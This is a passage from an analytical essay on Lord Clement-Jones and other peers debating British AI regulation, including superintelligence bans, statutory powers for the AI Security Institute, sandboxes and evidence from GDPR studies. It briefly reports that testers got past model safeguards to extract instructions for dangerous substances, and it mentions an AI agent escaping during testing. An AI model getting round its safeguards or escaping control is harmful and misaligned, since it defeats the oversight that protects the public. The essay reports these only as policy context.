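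The call's organisers launched it in September 2025 and asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but its text does not include a demand for a ban on superintelligence. The ban he described, with the same two conditions, is in the Statement on Superintelligence, a separate appeal from October 2025. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee had mentioned that statement earlier in the debate, saying that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed it. He appears to have conflated the two appeals.

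The slip matters because it is the nearest he came to endorsing a ban. If he believed he had signed up to one, he presumably favours it, which would be a change from 2023, when he rejected a moratorium. But he ended by saying it was clear what the government should do, without saying what that was. Other peers took clearer positions. Lord Strasburger, a fellow Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium and binding international regulation "our only hope", while the crossbencher Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable.

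His position on ControlAI is just as unclear. The campaign group wants to stop the development of superintelligence and helped Hunt and Fairfax with their debates. Clement-Jones listed its proposals with apparent approval: bans on deliberately developing superintelligence and on dangerous capabilities, proof of safety before deployment, and licences for advanced AI. He said more than 100 parliamentarians backed the campaign, but did not say he was one of them. Watson told peers in June that he had joined. Ahmed said the campaign had more than 125 supporters by late July, but did not name them.

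### What he asks for, beside three other peers

His most concrete proposal came on 16 June 2026, in a question that Westminster Brief lists under his name. The American government had just cut off access to two related Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The questioner said the AI Security Institute had found ways round the models' safeguards before their launch, including weaknesses that could let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway. The questioner asked whether ministers would give the institute a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches in Britain. The minister replied that the institute's tests had already led to advice for companies, and that sector regulators were best placed to manage the risks (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

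| Peer | Main request in 2026 | When it would take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fairfax | No superintelligence in Britain, and an international prohibition | Before development |
| Watson | Binding regulation of the most powerful models | During development |
| Tarassenko | An independent, statutory AI Security Institute to test models and advise on them | Before and after release |
| Clement-Jones | Binding legislation based on standards, and a power to block launches | Mainly before release |

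A power to block launches is stronger than anything Britain has now, but it does not fit well with his January argument. The institute could refuse a model only after a company had built it. The power would have done nothing about OpenAI's escaped agent, which was still in testing, and a company refused in Britain could launch elsewhere. Watson's demand is closer to the January argument, although he gave little detail of how the regulation would work.

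Tarassenko, an engineer, has given the institute the most thought. In January he asked for a consultation on legally requiring companies to open their models for testing. By June he had proposed a private member's bill to make the institute an independent statutory body, because a future government could otherwise close it overnight. The bill did not win a place in the ballot for parliamentary time. He told peers that Anthropic put the chance of AI improving itself by 2028 at more than half. He wanted the institute to be ready by then to advise on whether AI designed by other AI was safe or should be banned.

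Tarassenko would let ministers act on that advice through Henry VIII powers, which allow them to change acts of Parliament by regulation. Clement-Jones attacked such powers in the same June debate, over a different bill. Tarassenko's method would let the state respond faster to a dangerous model, but Clement-Jones wants Parliament to keep more control over ministers.

### Where his attention goes

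The subjects of Clement-Jones's Lords sessions are a better guide to how he spends his time than one powerful speech. Westminster Brief lists 25 sessions for him between 13 April and 8 September 2026, nine of them about AI. Three of the nine concerned general AI rules: a cross-sector AI law, the Council of Europe treaty and mandatory standards. Two were about Britain's dependence on foreign technology, two about work and one about AI in vaccine approvals. Only the question of 16 June was directly about the safety of frontier models. About five of the other 16 sessions were about children's safety online.

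The count covers less than five months and rests on titles and opening lines. It leaves out written questions, meetings and anything he said outside the chamber and its committees. Peers usually ask about a subject that somebody else has put on the agenda, so the list partly reflects other people's priorities. A count from January would look different, because he spoke on superintelligence three times that month. The listing also sometimes puts another speaker's words under his name, particularly in April. For 13 April it shows only the minister's reply, but Hansard's *Digital Safety* (2026) confirms that he asked about AI training for workers. If the 16 June entry contains a similar error, the count would have no frontier questions.

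The content of his speeches suggests the same. On 4 June he opened with the warnings of Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, then spent most of his time on competition, regulatory sandboxes and copyright. On 3 February, five days after his speech on the moratorium, ministers again took questions on superintelligence. Tarassenko asked for a group of experts to investigate the pace of progress towards it, while Clement-Jones raised the Council of Europe treaty (Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026)). His question was relevant because the treaty includes duties on risk management, but it addressed the problem he had just described only indirectly.

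### The opposite objection

Some scholars would say that he has moved too far towards frontier risk. In May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in *No need to wait for the future* that talk of future catastrophe diverts attention from present dangers. Their examples included recruitment software that favours men because it has learned from past hiring, and data centres that use large amounts of water. They were responding to Hinton's warnings and an open letter calling for a pause, not to Clement-Jones.

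They also said that AI was not on a path towards machines that could surpass human intelligence. That claim looks less plausible now, and much of the argument depended on it, since attention to a danger is only a diversion if the danger is remote. The worry about scarce political attention is still valid, because a minister can hold a summit on superintelligence and do nothing for someone whom an algorithm has rejected for a job.

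His record offers little evidence that one concern displaces the other. In July 2026, six months after his speeches on superintelligence, he asked ministers about software that screens job applications before a human sees them. If anything, he can be accused of bringing present harms into debates about other subjects.

In the debate of 8 January, Baroness Kidron offered a way to connect present harms with frontier risk. She argued that AI would escape human control because people had designed systems in which nobody was responsible and nobody could see clearly or intervene in time. Much the same failure lets a council use a biased algorithm without noticing. She probably underrates the technical problem, since a company could accept full responsibility for a model and still not know how to control it. But her argument explains why someone who has spent years on accountability might see frontier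 risk as more of the same work.

### Could one law serve both aims?

One law could cover both present harms and frontier risk if Parliament wrote separate duties for developers and for the organisations that use their systems. Some provisions would serve both purposes. Inspectors need access to a system whether they are looking for racial bias or for instructions on making a weapon, and a duty to report serious incidents would help with both. But thousands of employers and public bodies need rules about decisions that affect people, while only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the rules for them have to apply before release. A law containing only general principles, such as fairness and transparency, would leave Watson's gap open.

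Leong doubted in January that one bill could cover everything, because ministers might miss something. A more practical worry is that a broad bill would draw in every dispute about AI, including copyright, and delay the frontier provisions while peers and ministers fought over the rest. A short bill on the AI Security Institute could pass sooner, but the government might then be less willing to legislate again, leaving benefit claimants and job applicants no better protected. In June Clement-Jones asked for the cross-sector law and, if Westminster Brief's listing is right, asked twelve days later for new powers for the institute. He did not say which he would want first.

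## Does he put regulation before innovation?

In 2018 Clement-Jones chaired a committee that advised against a general AI law, and by 2026 he was asking ministers why they had not introduced one. The committee wrote that "Blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate," which left room for rules on particular uses and for a later change of mind. The law firm Cooley (2018), which had given evidence to the inquiry, noted both qualifications and the reason behind them, that each sector's regulator could best judge a new rule's effects in that sector. His position has changed more on who should enforce the rules. The committee saw no need for an AI regulator (Bird & Bird's *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*), but he now cites public demand for one.

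The change was visible by March 2024, when he supported Lord Holmes's AI bill and complained of the "timidity" of the government's white paper (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate*). The white paper had largely followed his own committee's method. In July 2025 he quoted the technology secretary's words about AI-assisted hacking and fraud to the government and asked why it was not moving faster. Lord Vallance, the minister, replied that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this" and promised a consultation, as Hansard records. Eleven months later a Labour peer, Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, was still asking when the consultation would start.

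His complaint about delay is fair, but he overstates what Labour promised. In June 2026 he told ministers that their own manifesto gave them a mandate for a cross-sector framework. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, recalls that the manifesto promised binding rules for a "handful" of companies (Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*). A government could keep that promise without passing the law he wants.

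### The law he has in mind

Clement-Jones has not published a draft of a general AI law, so his model has to be inferred from his speeches and narrower bills. He would scale duties to risk, as does the Canadian directive behind his algorithm bill, which requires heavier checks for systems that affect people more. He would base the duties on common international standards, require testing and monitoring, and give a regulator the power to enforce these requirements.

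The standard he mentions most readily is ISO 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. At a conference in May 2025 he said several companies were already adopting it. Navrina Singh, who runs the AI governance company Credo AI, told the same audience that the standard could not show what was happening inside a particular system, and that companies which treated it as a box to tick had already lost (Hogg). She sells an alternative, but her objection is sound. A company can manage its paperwork well and still deploy a biased hiring tool, so Clement-Jones's model also needs tests of the systems themselves.

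He gave his fullest economic argument later that month at an event called "Does regulation kill innovation?", which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) hosted. He said many businesses that could use AI hesitate because they do not know who would be liable if it went wrong or what the public would accept. Clear rules on bias, privacy and liability would settle those questions, he argued, so businesses would adopt AI with more confidence, customers would trust it, and developers whose home rules matched global standards could sell abroad more easily. He called regulation a possible "catalyst" for innovation and said there was good evidence for this, though the extracts the firm published name no study.

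The argument is stronger for buyers of AI than for developers. A hospital gains from knowing who pays if diagnostic software misses a tumour, while the start-up that wrote the software has to pay for the tests. His argument also conflates clear rules with strict ones. A law that clearly exempted developers from all liability would give investors certainty, but he would oppose it. Certainty is a reason to have clear rules, but he needs a separate argument, about trust, for strict ones.

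### Lord Holmes's case for one law

Holmes has made the same case for longer and in more detail. At his bill's second reading, he described people who didn't know AI was involved when software turned them down for a job, a loan or even a liver transplant (Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024)). He rejects the choice between heavy rules and a free hand as a "false dichotomy", and argues that "right-sized" regulation helps investors as well as citizens. As an example, he says regulation helped build a British telecoms industry.

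Holmes would put principles into statute, have businesses appoint officers responsible for AI, and require labels that would help with copyright claims. He also wants an AI authority. He argues in *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* that regulators now compete for the same few experts, and that the country gains nothing if the energy regulator hires a data scientist whom the communications regulator also needed.

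### The debate of 4 June 2026

Holmes secured a one-hour debate on a cross-sector AI law in June 2026, and most speakers wanted some form of legislation. The main doubts came from the Conservative and government sides. Those who raised them did not name Clement-Jones, but their arguments apply to a position he shares. He spoke before Lord Markham and the minister, so he could not reply to them.

Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, said that red tape would favour "well-resourced incumbents who can afford compliance departments" over new companies (Hansard). He also said developers already had a commercial reason to be safe, pointing out that Anthropic had voluntarily sent its Mythos model to the AI Security Institute for evaluation. If Britain needed rules at all, he wanted it to agree them with trading partners, starting with the United States, and base them on the American constitution's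 protection of free speech.

Evidence supports his point about small companies. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) cites survey figures showing that the smallest firms spend about eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. The figure covers regulation of every kind and compares small firms with medium ones, not with giants such as Google. Lighter duties for small companies would reduce the problem, and a law that scaled duties to risk could include them, but small companies are not always low-risk, since even a company of five people can build a dangerous product.

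Young's example of Anthropic is weaker because it shows that one company submitted one model for testing, while a law is mainly meant for companies that would not do so. Clement-Jones did not address either point in his speech.

Lord Markham accepted that AI needs controls in some areas, including encouragement of suicide, help with biological weapons and fake nude images. But he called AI "a winner-takes-all world" and feared that Britain would fall behind unless every country and terrorist group followed the same rules. He compared the danger to the defeat of the Aztecs by a small Spanish army with better technology. (Most of the men who besieged the Aztec capital were in fact Spain's local allies.)

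Markham's argument applies to limits on how powerful a model may be. It is barely relevant to most of what Clement-Jones asks for, because requiring a British employer to explain why its software rejected someone doesn't give a foreign army an advantage. Markham also assumes that other countries are choosing not to regulate. That week the American government had announced a process for vetting powerful models before release, although peers disagreed about whether it was compulsory.

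In December, the business secretary raised a more practical version of the worry by warning about losing access to foreign models (EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026)). Lord Black of Brentwood had offered a counterexample in June. The competition regulator had just imposed binding requirements on Google's search business, and Google responded by giving publishers more control over their work worldwide. The example shows that a threat to leave can be a bluff, even though Black chairs the News Media Association, which gains from those requirements, and a company with a huge British search business has more reason to stay than one deciding where to launch a new model.

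Lord Harper, another Conservative, held views closer to Clement-Jones's than their parties would suggest. He opposed a single AI regulator but supported a short act that would oblige existing regulators to apply a set of principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation. That would be a kind of cross-sector law. They differ over who should enforce such a law, and Clement-Jones has been vague about whether his independent regulator would replace existing regulators, coordinate them or fill the gaps between them.

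Baroness Lloyd, again replying for the government, agreed with other peers that regulation and growth are "not a trade-off". She repeated her January case for leaving AI to existing regulators, adding that each of them knows the competition in its own market. The government had written to 19 regulators in January, asking each for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI.

Holmes then asked Lloyd what happens in a field that has no competent regulator, and how people could expect consistent treatment across health, tax and benefits. She replied that consistency is not always the most important aim, which is a reasonable answer to his second question. She did not answer the first, which is the harder one for her policy because no single regulator is responsible for hiring.

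Clement-Jones's own speech lasted about two minutes and dealt more with the government's record than with the theory. He said that existing frameworks had left Amazon's cloud business outside the new digital competition rules after years of investigation. On copyright, he answered the claim that licensing is impossible by citing 274 commercial agreements between content providers and AI developers. These agreements show that some developers can pay for content, but not that a small developer could.

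### What the opinion polls show

He also told peers that 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. The figure comes from an Ada Lovelace Institute survey published in December 2025, which CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* describes as nationally representative. That support is high, but people usually favour a regulator with powers when the question doesn't mention the cost. An earlier survey, for the same institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 58% thought an independent regulator should ensure that AI is used safely (NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*). The gap is probably due more to the different questions than to a rise in support over one year.

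His second figure came from a question that does include a trade-off, and less than half (48%) rejected lighter rules as a way to keep pace with other countries.

In July he went further and told the Lords that nine in ten people "clearly want" mandatory standards like those Australia was adopting (Hansard). If he was relying on the same survey, he overstated its findings, because people who want a regulator do not necessarily want a particular set of rules.

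Other polls are more relevant to his argument about trust. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% of 3,513 UK residents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. Holmes used that figure in the Lords in November 2025 (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI*, which draws on a survey of 3,727 adults, warns that low trust can slow the spread of useful AI. The institute is enthusiastic about AI and wants the government's growth plans to succeed, so its agreement counts for more than another campaigner's would.

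These surveys support the first half of his argument, that trust matters and that people say rules would increase it. They cannot show that companies would invest more once a law had passed, or that people would use AI more, since people often use services they say they distrust.

### Sandboxes and the growth bill

Clement-Jones supports regulatory sandboxes. In May 2025 he called them a "really important way of de-risking AI development", because a company that takes part learns how its regulator understands the rules. A year later he attacked the government's Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create powers to run sandboxes across the economy.

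He objected to what happens after the trial. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) say that if a trial succeeds, the bill will allow the changes "to quickly be embedded permanently into law". Clement-Jones warned that this could become a "Henry VIII power grab", although he admitted he had not seen the bill's text.

His two positions are compatible, given a distinction in guidance that the government published five weeks later. *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) distinguishes advisory sandboxes, which offer guidance within existing rules, from regulatory ones, which suspend or change some of those rules. An advisory sandbox can provide the benefit he praised in 2025, but the bill is about regulatory sandboxes. The guidance says ministers could "lay legislation" to make successful changes permanent. Ministers normally use that phrase for regulations, which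 Parliament can accept or reject but hardly ever amend.

He is right to ask who makes the permanent decision, but some laws need to change. British shipping law assumes that a ship has a master and crew on board, and a successful trial of crewless ships would be pointless if the law stayed the same. The government says the bill is "not about deregulation" and promises safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights. Whether these safeguards are adequate depends largely on how much time and evidence Parliament gets before it votes on each change.

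The power may also work more slowly than ministers hope. Carr (2026), in *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, thought the bill had a reasonably good chance of helping regulators adapt faster, but he doubted that it could make sandbox changes permanent quickly and expected it to make the system more complex. In September the chancellor, John Healey, said the powers would be ready to use in 2027, and the bill had not yet delivered them (HM Treasury, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026).

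### Evidence on regulation and innovation

The best evidence for sandboxes comes from finance. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox run by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority than comparable companies that had not entered. This fits Clement-Jones's claim that investors value clarity about the rules. However, the regulator chose which companies to admit, and investors may have treated admission as a seal of approval, which a law covering every company could not provide.

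EU data protection law is a closer comparison with the law he wants, because it applies to the whole economy, and the evidence on its effects is mostly against him. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law, which took effect in 2018, drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Some of those apps may have depended on collecting data that their users would rather have kept private, and a count of apps does not measure the value of privacy. But the fall in new apps is hard to reconcile with the idea that clear rules encourage people to build things.

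Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tested something close to Young's argument. They tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became about 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. Young's worry about incumbents is well founded, at least in the short run.

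Neither study covers AI. Data protection law placed duties on almost every website and app, while Clement-Jones wants the heaviest duties to fall on the riskiest AI systems. Still, the studies suggest that a badly targeted law would hurt the small British companies he says regulation would help. They leave his point about adoption largely untested, because they measure the supply of technology, not whether hospitals or councils became more willing to buy it.

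The EU's AI Act scales duties to risk, and its rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for those uses to December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Clement-Jones also wants to base a British law on standards. If Parliament set the duties before the standards existed, companies would have a deadline but no clear way to meet it, creating the uncertainty he says regulation would remove.
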